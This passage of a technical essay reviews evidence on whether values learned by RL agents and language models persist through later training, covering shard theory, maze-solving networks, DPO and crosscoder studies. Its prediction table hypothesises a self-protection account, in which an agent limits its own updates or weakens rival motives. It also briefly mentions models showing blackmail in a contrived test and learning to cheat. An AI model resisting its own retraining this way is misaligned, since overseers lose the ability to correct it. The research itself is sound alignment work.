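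Hennes and colleagues showed why this matters when conditions change. They had agents play a coin-matching game against an opponent who chose heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails afterwards. By the switch, the policy-gradient agent had almost stopped choosing tails, so its score for tails rose slowly even though tails now won every round. An agent following the discrete-time replicator equation adapted much faster. With a similar delay, a rare rival would gain influence slowly against a dominant diamond shard, but the diamond shard would also recover slowly if it became rare.

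Wentworth's claim therefore depends heavily on the training method. Barzdukas and colleagues note that the natural gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it would change the agent's probabilities, recovers the replicator equation. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) connects the equation to PPO, a popular policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In an idealised version with very small steps, PPO follows replicator dynamics, with a critic's estimates in place of the true rewards. So, in theory, exponential growth is possible in some fairly ordinary training setups.

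Barzdukas and colleagues proved that even with a plain policy gradient, the share of every policy that earns less than the highest reward eventually shrinks to nothing. This agrees with Wentworth's later remark that his argument didn't need exponential growth. They also proved that if two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts with the larger share increases its lead. This helps Turner's argument, because a diamond shard that formed early would benefit as long as no rival earned more.

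However, the shares in a mixture must add up to one, so one policy can only grow at another's expense, whereas activation strengths in Lang's model have no fixed total. Suppose the agent finds a glass imitation that it can tell from a diamond but the designers can't. The diamond shard is inactive, so it gets no gradient. The lookalike shard bids to approach the imitation, and the designers' mistaken reward strengthens the shard. If training updates both its activation strength and its bid, each speeds up the other's growth, and the shard's influence can grow roughly exponentially for a while. Growth slows once the agent reliably approaches imitations. The diamond shard has lost no strength, and when the agent meets a real diamond, both shards bid to approach it.

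This is close to Turner's prediction that the agent would come to value both. In this model, the diamond shard loses strength only when it bids against something that earns more reward, for example when the agent must choose between a diamond and a large pile of convincing glass. Wentworth's argument is much stronger if the network makes shards compete for a fixed amount of control. It would also be stronger if weight decay removed redundant shards, because the lookalike shard can do nearly everything the diamond shard does.

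### How a loss in mazes reaches other contexts

So far the model has treated every context separately, so a shard could lose all its strength in mazes and keep it everywhere else. A network uses the same weights in many contexts, which means that an update in a maze also changes the diamond shard's strength in other places. For a small step of size α in maze context *m*, the change in another context *o* is roughly

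Δa₀(o) = α · K(o, m) · Cov_m(A, f₀)

Here K(o, m) measures how much a training step in one context changes the shard's strength in the other. It is the same kind of quantity as the neural tangent kernel that Turner mentioned. If K is zero, the shard loses strength only in the maze.

Suppose K is 0.3 between the bad junction and a room with a diamond in it, and 1 for a direct update in the room. Each update at the junction then lowers the diamond shard's strength in the room by about 0.06. Each update in the room raises it by p(1 − p), where *p* is now the probability of approaching the diamond. If training is split equally between the two, these effects balance when the agent approaches the diamond 93 per cent of the time, so the shard loses little influence. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. When junctions make up more than about 80 per cent of the training, updates in the room can't restore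 the shard's strength as fast as updates at the junction reduce it, at least until the agent has learned the junction and the updates there shrink. With no spillover, the proportion wouldn't matter. The answer to Turner's quantitative question therefore depends largely on how similarly the part of the network that activates the diamond shard responds to mazes and to rooms with diamonds, and on how much of the training takes place in mazes.

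Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out a small case of this exactly. Their agent has to learn one action in one context and the opposite action in another, and a single shared weight favours one action over the other in both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two contexts. Then

dJ₁/dt = 2h₁² − h₁h₂, where hₖ = Jₖ(1 − Jₖ)

The second term comes from the shared weight. If the agent approaches diamonds correctly 95 per cent of the time and solves the maze 50 per cent of the time, h₁ is 0.0475 and h₂ is 0.25, so the rate is negative and the agent gets worse at approaching diamonds while it learns the maze. The nearly mastered skill produces too little gradient to offset the maze's effect on the shared weight. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region, which is one of the conditions that Wentworth said would be enough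 for his argument.

In their model, though, the diamond skill recovers once the agent has mastered the maze, because the maze's gradient fades. As long as both tasks stay in training, the only stable outcome is mastery of both. If the designers stop training with diamonds altogether, the diamond skill doesn't recover. Starting from the same point, training on the maze alone until the agent solves it 99 per cent of the time would reduce its success with diamonds from 95 to about 66 per cent.

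Recovery can also be slow. The factor J(1 − J) is as small at 1 per cent success as at 99 per cent, because an agent that rarely does the right thing rarely gets rewarded for it. With eight conflicting contexts instead of two, the agent learned a few together and then one at a time, with each delay far longer than the last. The delays disappeared when Schaul and colleagues trained the agent by supervised learning, which shows it the right answer even when it wouldn't have found that answer itself. A diamond shard that had lost almost all its influence could therefore be slow to return even if the designers started rewarding it again. Schaul and colleagues point out that many reinforcement learners don't show these delays, possibly because of common engineering tricks.

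The language-model experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues is a more dramatic example of spillover, although they designed it to be one. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to answer multiple-choice science questions as one of two characters. A label in front of each question marked it as distribution A or B, but the questions themselves were the same. "Alice" answered correctly on A and refused on B, and "Bob" did the opposite. After this training, the model chose each character about half the time.

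They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B. It had hardly forgotten any science, since it could still answer the same questions with the other label. Training on B instead produced the opposite result. The pattern also appeared in three other models, and when the characters reasoned in different languages instead of having different names.

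The reward strengthened the choice of Alice, which the model used on both kinds of question, but it never penalised good answers on B. The diamond agent would be similar if its network decided early on whether to act as a diamond seeker or a puzzle solver and then kept to that everywhere. Rewarding puzzle solving in mazes could then stop it seeking diamonds in places where its reward had never changed. If the agent instead combines shards separately in each context, as in Lang's equation, the loss of diamond seeking should be much more local.

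Spillover can also help a shard. A pattern that is useful in many environments gets updates from all of them, so it can outgrow patterns that each work better in a single environment. *Physics of RL* illustrates this with a toy model in which an agent can either reason about how to get reward or rely on a skill specific to the environment. Each approach has its own success rate, learning speed and degree of transfer to other environments. If reasoning about reward is rare at first but more successful, and it transfers well while the local skills hardly transfer, it takes over once training includes enough different environments. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this requires. The model assumes, among other things, that transfer effects simply add up, and its author warns against taking the details too seriously.

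The diamond shard could benefit in this way if finding the diamond is a useful guide in every task, and Turner's curriculum ends each task with a diamond to make this likely. The general interest in exploring that Soares worries about could also benefit. Lang's equation allows either outcome, depending on which shard's bids are better across the whole curriculum and how far the updates generalize.

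### What each account predicts

The predictions below assume that weight decay and training on other tasks continue. Each row assumes that only the account's mechanism maintains anything, although a real agent might have several mechanisms at once. The displacement account, which combines Soares's and Wentworth's objections, is mainly about influence, so its predictions about the recogniser are weak. The self-protection account applies only once the agent understands how training changes it, and only if its diamond shard bids for plans that lead to more diamonds later.

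| Account | Diamond reward stops | Predictive training stops | A rival shard performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward credit (Turner) | The recogniser fades. The shard's influence fades with it, and faster if seeking diamonds costs reward elsewhere. | The recogniser and the shard's influence both last while the shard still earns reward. | The shard loses influence where the rival's bids are better. The recogniser lasts if the shard still earns credit in enough other contexts. |
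| Usefulness for prediction (Lang) | The recogniser lasts. Nothing maintains the shard's influence, so it fades. | The recogniser fades, and the shard loses its influence because it has nothing to respond to. | The recogniser lasts. The shard can lose influence in one task after another. |
| Displacement (Soares, Wentworth) | Other shards take over quickly. The recogniser may last. | Little changes directly. The shard's influence depends on whether a rival earns more. | The rival takes over, possibly in all contexts. The recogniser may last. |
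| Self-protection | The agent limits the updates, so both last. | Both last if the agent can already protect its weights, but it stops improving at predicting its own changes. | The agent weakens the rival or avoids the tasks that strengthen it, so both last. |

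## Evidence on whether concepts survive when their influence changes

Several research groups have looked inside trained networks and measured quantities close to retention and influence. Their results suggest that training on reward can produce a recogniser without a separate prediction task, and that a feature can remain in a network after later training stops it from affecting behaviour. It is much less clear why the feature remains.

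### A network that tracks cheese

The nearest real counterpart to the diamond agent is a network that finds cheese in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained it for their work on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something its designers didn't intend. The network's input is a small colour image of the maze, and it can move in four directions or stay put. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The researchers trained the network with PPO, the policy-gradient method mentioned earlier, for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes, with no separate prediction task. They always put the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

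*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study that Turner supervised, then tested the finished network with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The researchers kept about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71 per cent of these, and often headed for the corner instead. Three distances together predicted with 82 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which should be irrelevant to an agent that has to follow the corridors. The researchers concluded that the sight of nearby cheese activates cheese-seeking, as one would expect of a shard. The effect was small, however, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

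They then looked for the part of the network that responds to the cheese. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels whose values were high where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced their values with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should redirect the agent when it isn't.

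Across 200 mazes, swapping in numbers from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40 per cent of cases. Numbers from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11 per cent, so the channels also carry some other information. The contrast was weaker across all the squares of 30 mazes. Action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26 per cent with the cheese in a random place and 0.88 per cent with it in the same place, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 per cent for 11 randomly chosen channels. The contrast may be weaker partly because most squares offer no real choice, so the cheese hardly matters there.

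When the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 values to 5.5, in a single channel, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the agent's action probabilities along the direct path to each target. On 13-by-13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, so the network probably has other circuits that track cheese. The edits also worked poorly for targets far from the route to the top-right corner.

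### What the maze network implies about credit

The network developed channels that track cheese and affect its choices, even though no one had trained it to describe images or predict what it would see next. This is good evidence for one part of Turner's account, that a recogniser can form because it helps an agent earn reward.

"Reward alone" may be slightly too strong, because agents trained with PPO usually have a critic that predicts future reward and often shares most of its layers with the policy. If it did here, the network learned to represent cheese partly by being trained to predict reward.

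Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks in the same project, with the cheese in a corner block that ranged from one square to fifteen by fifteen. Mini and colleagues found that the networks with the two smallest blocks didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right region at all. With a block of one square, the cheese is always in the same place, so an agent that goes to the corner does as well as one that looks for cheese. Recognising cheese wouldn't improve the agent's decisions, so training wouldn't reinforce it. The behaviour of these networks fits this reasoning, although they might have had cheese channels that they didn't use.

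The experiments also address whether an agent's motives are separate enough to count as shards. The researchers calculated how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted this difference while the agent was moving. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. A second edit attracted the agent to the top-right corner, and when the researchers applied both edits, each had its usual effect. The two motives are therefore at least partly separable in this network, even though the circuits for cheese are spread over many channels.

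Cheese earned a reward until the last step of training, and Mini and colleagues studied the network without training it further, so they did not test whether the cheese channels persist without that reward. If the network were trained on another task with no reward for cheese, the channels might fade within a few thousand updates or stay indefinitely.

### Registering the cheese and walking past it

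The maze network shows that recognising a goal and pursuing it can be separate. Subtracting the cheese edit usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the agent, but adding it didn't make the agent seek the cheese more strongly. This makes sense if the edited channels mainly record where the cheese is. They look more like a recogniser than a whole value, and the agent's interest in cheese depends on how later layers use that information.

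*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines those later layers in the same network. Many channels in the last convolutional layer turned out to work like instructions to go up, right, down or left. These instructions lead the agent to the cheese when it is in its usual region, but often to the top right when it is elsewhere, even though channels in the middle of the network can still track the cheese. In such mazes, the network apparently detects the cheese but still directs the agent past it.

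The recogniser's influence therefore varies between contexts even when the network's weights are fixed. Later training could presumably also change that influence while leaving the recogniser intact, but behaviour alone wouldn't show whether this had happened. In the same work on goal misgeneralisation, agents that had always found a coin at the end of a level often ran to the end when the coin was somewhere else. They could have had a coin recogniser and ignored it, or never formed one.

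### Toxic features that training bypassed

A language model provides a clearer case of a concept surviving after it loses its influence. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how training stops GPT2-medium, a small and now very old model, from producing toxic text. Each layer contains thousands of small units. A unit has a trigger, which responds to certain patterns in the activations that reach it, and an output, which makes some words more likely when the unit fires.

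The researchers first trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's activations, with 94 per cent accuracy. They then looked for units whose outputs pointed in the same direction as the classifier, and found that many of these promoted insults and obscenities. Next they trained the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Developers use DPO for much the same purpose as policy gradient methods, but it isn't one, because the model doesn't act and get a reward. After about 6,000 pairs, the model's average toxicity score on provocative prompts had fallen from 0.453 to 0.208.

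The toxic units had hardly changed, as every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means that two sets of numbers point in the same direction. But the toxic units fired less, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the activations away from the patterns that triggered these units. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the triggers of seven toxic units by ten, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

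In Lang's equation, this looks like a fall in activation strength while the bid stays the same. The result shows that a bid can survive in the weights after losing most of its influence, and that a small change can restore that influence. It doesn't show that the lower activation of those units explains the whole reduction in toxicity, because multiplying a trigger by ten is a strong intervention that could make up for changes elsewhere in the model.

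The result also gives little support to either account of why features stay. The DPO training included no next-word prediction, and the preference data discouraged toxic text, so neither prediction nor reward was maintaining the toxic units. They seem to have survived because such short training barely changed any weights.

### Old skills under a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, had reached a similar conclusion using tasks simple enough that they knew what the network had to compute. They trained small transformers to count how often a letter such as *a* appeared in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead. Some of the fine-tuning strings contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer on them by counting the *a*s and adding one.

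That seems to be what the networks learned. The researchers called this small addition a wrapper. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and damaged the ability to count *b*. A simple classifier could also still read the number of *a*s from the network's internal activations, although the network's answers no longer reported it.

This is strong evidence of retention, but the fine-tuning task still required counting *a*, which favored keeping the old circuit. A better test uses new data with no such pattern, so that the old count is useless. The researchers ran this test on a transformer whose weights they had compiled directly from a counting program. With a low learning rate, the network still attended to the *a*s. With a higher one, its attention moved away from them, but only when counting *a* no longer helped.

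The old computation therefore lasted if the new task used it or if training used a low learning rate. This fits the general idea behind Turner's account, that training preserves the circuits it relies on, although the training signal here was correct labels rather than reward. In experiments with low learning rates, a feature can also appear robust because training has put little pressure on it.

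Jain and colleagues ran a similar test on models that write short children's stories. One kind of fine-tuning cut the share of stories with a plot twist to 12 per cent, the same as for a model whose original training had included no twists. When the researchers then trained both models to produce twists, the fine-tuned model reached 56 per cent after 30 updates, while the other reached only 31 per cent. After 3,000 updates this advantage had gone, and the other model was slightly ahead. Something that helped with relearning had evidently survived the fine-tuning, though it isn't clear what.

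### What reinforcement learning changes in larger models

The toxicity and wrapper studies used small models and no policy gradient. Newer work compares much larger language models before and after reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined ten models and seven training algorithms, including DPO. Training changed only about 5 to 30 per cent of the parameters. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 86 per cent of parameters were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

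The changed parameters were spread fairly evenly over nearly all the layers. When the researchers repeated the training but allowed only those parameters to change, they got almost the same model. Two runs with different random seeds changed many of the same parameters, with an overlap of about 60 per cent, compared with the 37 per cent expected by chance.

Lee and colleagues had guessed that the KL penalty kept the changes in their model small. Mukherjee and colleagues found little sign of this in a larger model, where 69.8 per cent of the parameters stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. The size of the changes depended more on whether the training examples resembled what the model would already have written. A policy-gradient agent's examples always do, because it learns from its own attempts. When the researchers used DPO on unfamiliar text, more than 90 per cent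 of the parameters changed.

Most of a model's concepts aren't necessarily safe just because reinforcement learning leaves most of its weights unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99 per cent of the parameters receive a gradient at each step. Most of the resulting changes disappear because models usually run in a number format called BF16, which stores only two or three significant digits. A change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight gets rounded away.

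For example, a weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes. At a typical learning rate for this kind of training, one update moves the weight by about 0.000003, so changing the rounded value would take roughly 26 updates in the same direction. The training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes can add up. Miahi and Belilovsky cite another group's finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses the more precise format throughout.

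Rounding may not be the full explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that it makes an existing bias more visible. In that study, the weights that matter most to the main directions of the original weight matrices changed less often during reinforcement learning than chance would predict. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) again found few visible changes in BF16, whichever algorithm the developers had used, but the number grew as training went on. It also found that most of the changes were in the middle layers, and that different reinforcement-learning runs moved the weights in directions with little similarity. These results make a single stable subnetwork seem less likely than it did in 2025.

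Counting changed weights is a poor way to measure retention. Lee and colleagues' model went from toxic to fairly polite with almost no change in any weight, so small changes can have a large effect when they all point in the same direction.

### Comparing features before and after

A more direct method is to compare what the two models represent. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, started with two Qwen models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They trained one copy of each by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning, on the same data. They then used a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate set of output weights for each model, so the researchers could compare how much of it each model contained:

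score = ‖W_tuned‖ / (‖W_original‖ + ‖W_tuned‖)

A score of 0 means only the original model has the feature, 1 means only the retrained model has it, and 0.5 means they share it equally. Most features scored close to 0.5 after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes and largely preserved the original model's representations.

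The researchers also found a small set of features that were more active in the retrained model when it solved problems the original model had failed. Disabling these features made the retrained model worse at a range of tasks, and amplifying them in the original model improved its performance, even on new tasks. Evidently the original model already had the features, and reinforcement learning increased their influence. This resembles Turner's expectation that reward will build on what predictive training has already produced, but it also fits Lang's view that prediction creates the concepts.

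A network can keep most of its features and still perform far worse on tasks it used to handle. On a test of common-sense questions, the larger Qwen model scored 77.6 per cent before retraining, 76.1 per cent after reinforcement learning and 30.1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Yet the supervised version also shared most of its features with the original. It may have scored lower because it no longer used those features in the same way.

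Crosscoders have their own problems. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), one crosscoder had 819 features reserved for the original model, 819 for the version trained to use software tools, and 6,554 shared by both. The researchers fixed these numbers in the design, so the counts don't show how many features training created. The crosscoder also changed the behaviour it was meant to measure. When the tool-using model ran on the crosscoder's reconstruction of its activations, its rate of correct tool use rose from 19 to about 50 per cent.

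Still, the older picture seems to hold up fairly well in larger models. Later training mostly changes how a model uses its existing features, and reinforcement learning disturbs them less than supervised fine-tuning does. However, the literal claim that most of the network takes no part in the training doesn't hold up. These comparisons also track features in general. None of them tests whether the recogniser for a specific value is still there after training has removed that value's influence.

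### Concepts that last because nothing removes them

There is a duller explanation for much of this retention, which is that the training is too short and gentle to remove anything. Many developers use a form of weight decay that shrinks each weight, at every update, by the learning rate times a decay setting. With the learning rate from Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments and a common decay setting of 0.1, the fraction removed is

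0.000003 × 0.1 = 0.0000003

After 8,000 updates, a weight that nothing maintained would have lost about a quarter of one per cent of its size, which is often too little to change its rounded value. The weight would take more than three million updates to fall to 37 per cent of its original size. A concept could therefore survive a run of this kind even if neither reward nor prediction helped to maintain it.

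In the language-model studies, updates for the new task would be the main source of damage to a recogniser, and they seem to do little harm when the model generates the examples itself. Most features survive, which is reassuring for anyone who wants a concept to outlast a typical training run, though a much longer run might have a different result. Their survival doesn't favour either Turner's explanation or Lang's.

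### Prediction tasks and lost capacity

Reinforcement learners often get an extra prediction task, such as guessing the next image, because reward alone may give them little to learn from. Adding or removing such a task is the most direct way to test Lang's idea.

A higher score in the game wouldn't be enough to confirm that the prediction task preserves the recogniser, since the task might only help the agent form its features sooner. A better test would compare agents that already have the recogniser, some of which keep predicting while the others stop. The researcher would then have to check for the recogniser directly, because an agent can lose a concept it doesn't need without losing any reward.

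Capacity loss also complicates Jain and colleagues' retraining test. A network that trains for a long time on changing targets can become worse at learning anything new, and reinforcement learners are especially prone to this because their data and expected rewards change as they improve. If an agent that has stopped seeking cheese is slow to learn to seek it again, its cheese recogniser may be gone, or the network may have become slow at learning in general. A researcher could separate these possibilities by also measuring how fast the network learns something unrelated.

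Capacity loss could also produce results that wrongly seem to support Lang's account. A prediction task might keep the whole network adaptable, which would help it form and repair many kinds of features, including ones that are useless for prediction. To rule this out, the researcher could have one group of agents predict images that include cheese and another group predict images with the cheese edited out. Representing cheese would help only with the first task, so if Lang's account is right, only the first group should keep the recogniser.

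### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The experiment that would best distinguish Turner's account from Lang's starts with an agent that has had both predictive training and reward for diamonds, and already seeks diamonds. Researchers would make four copies and teach them all a new task, such as collecting keys, in mazes that still contain diamonds. During this training, one copy would keep both the predictive training and the diamond reward, one only the predictive training, one only the diamond reward, and one neither. All four would be trained with weight decay throughout.

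The copies with only one kind of training matter most, because the table of predictions lists opposite outcomes for them. If both keep the recogniser, either mechanism may be enough on its own. The copy with neither kind of training is the control. If it also keeps the recogniser, then either the key task uses the recogniser or the training hasn't put enough pressure on it, and we can conclude little from the other results.

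The training would therefore have to be long or forceful enough for weight decay to matter. At the learning rate in the language-model example, shrinking an unused weight to 5 per cent of its original size would take about ten million updates. Small agents that start from random weights often train with a learning rate of around 0.0005, at which the same decay setting would take about 60,000 updates.

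To test whether the network retained the concept, the researchers would train a classifier to predict the diamond's position from the network's activations. They would need to compare it with a classifier trained on an untrained network's activations, because the diamond is visible in the image and even random layers would pass on some information about its position. They would also have to check the original diamond channels separately, because a classifier that used the whole layer might miss the change if the network had built a new diamond circuit while the old one faded. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a version of the crosscoder that could help, since it follows the same feature through a series of models trained on one task after another.

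To measure influence, researchers could repeat the test Mini and colleagues used, replacing the diamond channels' activations at a fork with activations from a maze where the diamond is somewhere else. Activations from a maze with the diamond in the same place would serve as the comparison. If a copy had kept the concept but lost the motive, it would do well on the classifier test, and replacing the activations would hardly change its choices.

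Each study of trained networks covers only part of this design. Mini and colleagues studied a maze network trained on reward without a separate prediction task, but didn't change the reward and continue training. Lee and colleagues trained a model against toxic text without continuing next-word prediction, and didn't compare it with a matching model that continued prediction training. Shi and colleagues compared two kinds of retraining, but didn't vary prediction and reward independently. The maze network would be a practical place to start, because it has only 3.5 million parameters and researchers have already identified its cheese channels.

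## Evidence on whether early values keep steering behaviour

Other researchers have measured behaviour directly, because finding a feature inside a network doesn't show that an early value still influences what the network does. They teach a language model to behave in some way, train it on something else, and check how much of the first behaviour is left. At least one of the two stages is usually supervised fine-tuning, so these experiments are an imperfect match for the diamond agent.

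### Opinions that later training left alone

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed the opinions of four models through post-training. Two were versions of Llama 3, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two were versions of Qwen 3, with 4 and 8 billion. The researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. (Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and found 92 per cent agreement.)

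They call a model's average probabilities for the three stances its "value" on that topic. This is looser than defining a value as a recogniser with connections to action. It measures the opinions a model writes when asked, which could change without much change in how the model acts.

The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and an older OpenAI model, or Alpaca, which contains artificial instructions with answers. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration had risen by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. After Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer had risen by only one point and that of a supportive answer by 15. The examples leaned the same way, with 72 per cent of those on similar topics neutral in WildChat and 67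 per cent supportive in Alpaca. People mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the changes in opinion were unintended.

In the second stage, called preference optimisation, the researchers trained the models on pairs of answers, one of which was marked as better. DPO and a similar method, SimPO, don't train on reward. PPO does, and it is the only one of the three that resembles the diamond agent's training. For PPO, the researchers first trained a separate reward model on the pairs, then had the language model write its own answers and rewarded it according to the reward model's scores.

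Training on two popular preference datasets left the opinions from the first stage mostly unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, which seems to understate it slightly. PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 5 points on abortion but by 20 on climate change, where SimPO raised it by 27.

Their explanation is that the better and worse answers in these datasets usually took the same stance and differed in things like length and tone. This fits the covariance result from the model of shards, in which a shard gains strength only if its bids favour better-than-average actions. If supportive and opposing answers earn the same reward, the reward does not push the model towards either stance.

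The researchers tested this explanation with 9,453 new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The supportive answer was always the preferred one in one version of the data and never in the other. On immigration, DPO made the smaller Llama much more supportive when the data favoured support, with a drift of 0.53 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. When the data favoured opposition, the model moved only partway, and opposition didn't become its main stance. SimPO produced a drift of 0.15 towards support, and PPO produced almost no drift in either direction.

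Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation can override values from supervised fine-tuning if the data gives a strong enough signal. Their results support a weaker claim, because the largest change strengthened a stance the model already leaned towards.

PPO's result is harder to square with the covariance result, because the reward now did depend on the stance. The likely reason is the KL penalty. If π₀ is the original policy, r the reward and κ the strength of the penalty, the policy that does best under both is

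π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / κ)

Suppose a model opposes immigration in 5 per cent of its answers, and those answers earn one point more than any others. With the penalty weight κ at 1, the best policy opposes it only 13 per cent of the time. With κ at 0.25, this rises to 74 per cent. Consistent with this, Bhatia and colleagues found that a weaker penalty allowed more drift. Training also has few chances to reward a stance the model rarely takes.

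Much of the experiment's result came from the penalty, which the diamond agent doesn't have, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reward credit or prediction keeps a value in place.

### The same pattern in Gemini

Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with much larger models in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. They applied only Google's supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the versions Google had released. The fine-tuned and released models had very similar scores on a range of safety tests, which the researchers had not expected.

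This is closer to the case that matters, because full post-training for a model like Gemini normally includes a lot of reinforcement learning. If that training had steadily replaced early values with whatever helps on hard tasks, as Soares expects for the diamond agent, the released models should have looked different. Turner could count this in his favour. However, the later rewards may have had little to do with safety, in which case safety behaviour would have stayed the same whichever account is right. The tests might also miss a change that shows up only in long tasks.

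Another complication is that earlier models may have written some of the supervised examples after their own reinforcement learning. Those examples could carry the effects of reward into a model that has never received any. A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, lists three traits that the fine-tuned Gemini models had and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the data often worked surprisingly poorly.

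Azarbal and colleagues found something similar when a model learned to cheat from honest programs. Both results suggest that a model can pick up a trait from examples that don't openly display it. The follow-up discusses seven possible reasons, so we should be careful about treating it as support for Turner's view of what training strengthens.

### Learning from one's own attempts

The diamond agent learns from its own actions, and there is good evidence that learning this way makes a network forget less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They then tested abilities the models already had, such as common sense and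 programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot.

The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of these abilities, while supervised copies that did equally well on the new task lost much more.

To find out why, the researchers built a small version of the problem. They trained a simple network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then continued training it on the digits alone to see how much it would forget about clothing. The digit task only required the network to get odd or even right, so it could call a 4 an 8 and still be correct. This left it with many equally good ways to succeed.

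They measured how far each network had moved on the digit task with the KL divergence from the original policy π₀ to the new policy π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log( π₀(y) / π(y) )

Suppose the network is shown a 4 and initially assigns a probability of 60 per cent to 4, 10 per cent to 8 and 30 per cent to 9. It could learn to assign 85 per cent to 4, 14 per cent to 8 and 1 per cent to 9, a divergence of about 0.78. Or it could learn to assign 98 per cent to 8 and 1 per cent to each of the others, a divergence of about 3.25. Either way it gets the parity right 99 per cent of the time, but the second change moves it much further from its original probabilities.

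Reinforcement learning tends to find the first kind of solution. The network samples from its usual answers and reward makes the correct ones more likely, so training doesn't push it to label every even digit an 8. Supervised training pushes the network towards whatever labels it is given, even if they are far from its usual answers.

In this small experiment, the divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the networks forgot about clothing, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34 and 58 per cent. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would move the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reward itself doesn't seem to be what protects old abilities.

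That result fits poorly with a simple reading of Turner's account, because the network kept much of its ability to recognise clothing even though nobody was rewarding it for doing so. It fits better with another of his expectations, that updates make small changes to what a network already does. Lang's explanation doesn't apply either, since neither kind of training included any prediction about clothing. The older abilities lasted because the new training changed them little.

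### How far the KL rule goes

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main finding with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve number puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks. Supervised training on the puzzles raised the largest Llama's score on them by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on the other tasks by 36.4. Reinforcement learning raised its puzzle score by 60.4 points without lowering its average on the other tasks.

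They also tried to isolate the cause. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. A simpler policy-gradient method learned the new tasks less well but forgot about as little. Supervised training on answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but there was much less when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Forgetting seems to be reduced by training on examples from a model close to the current one.

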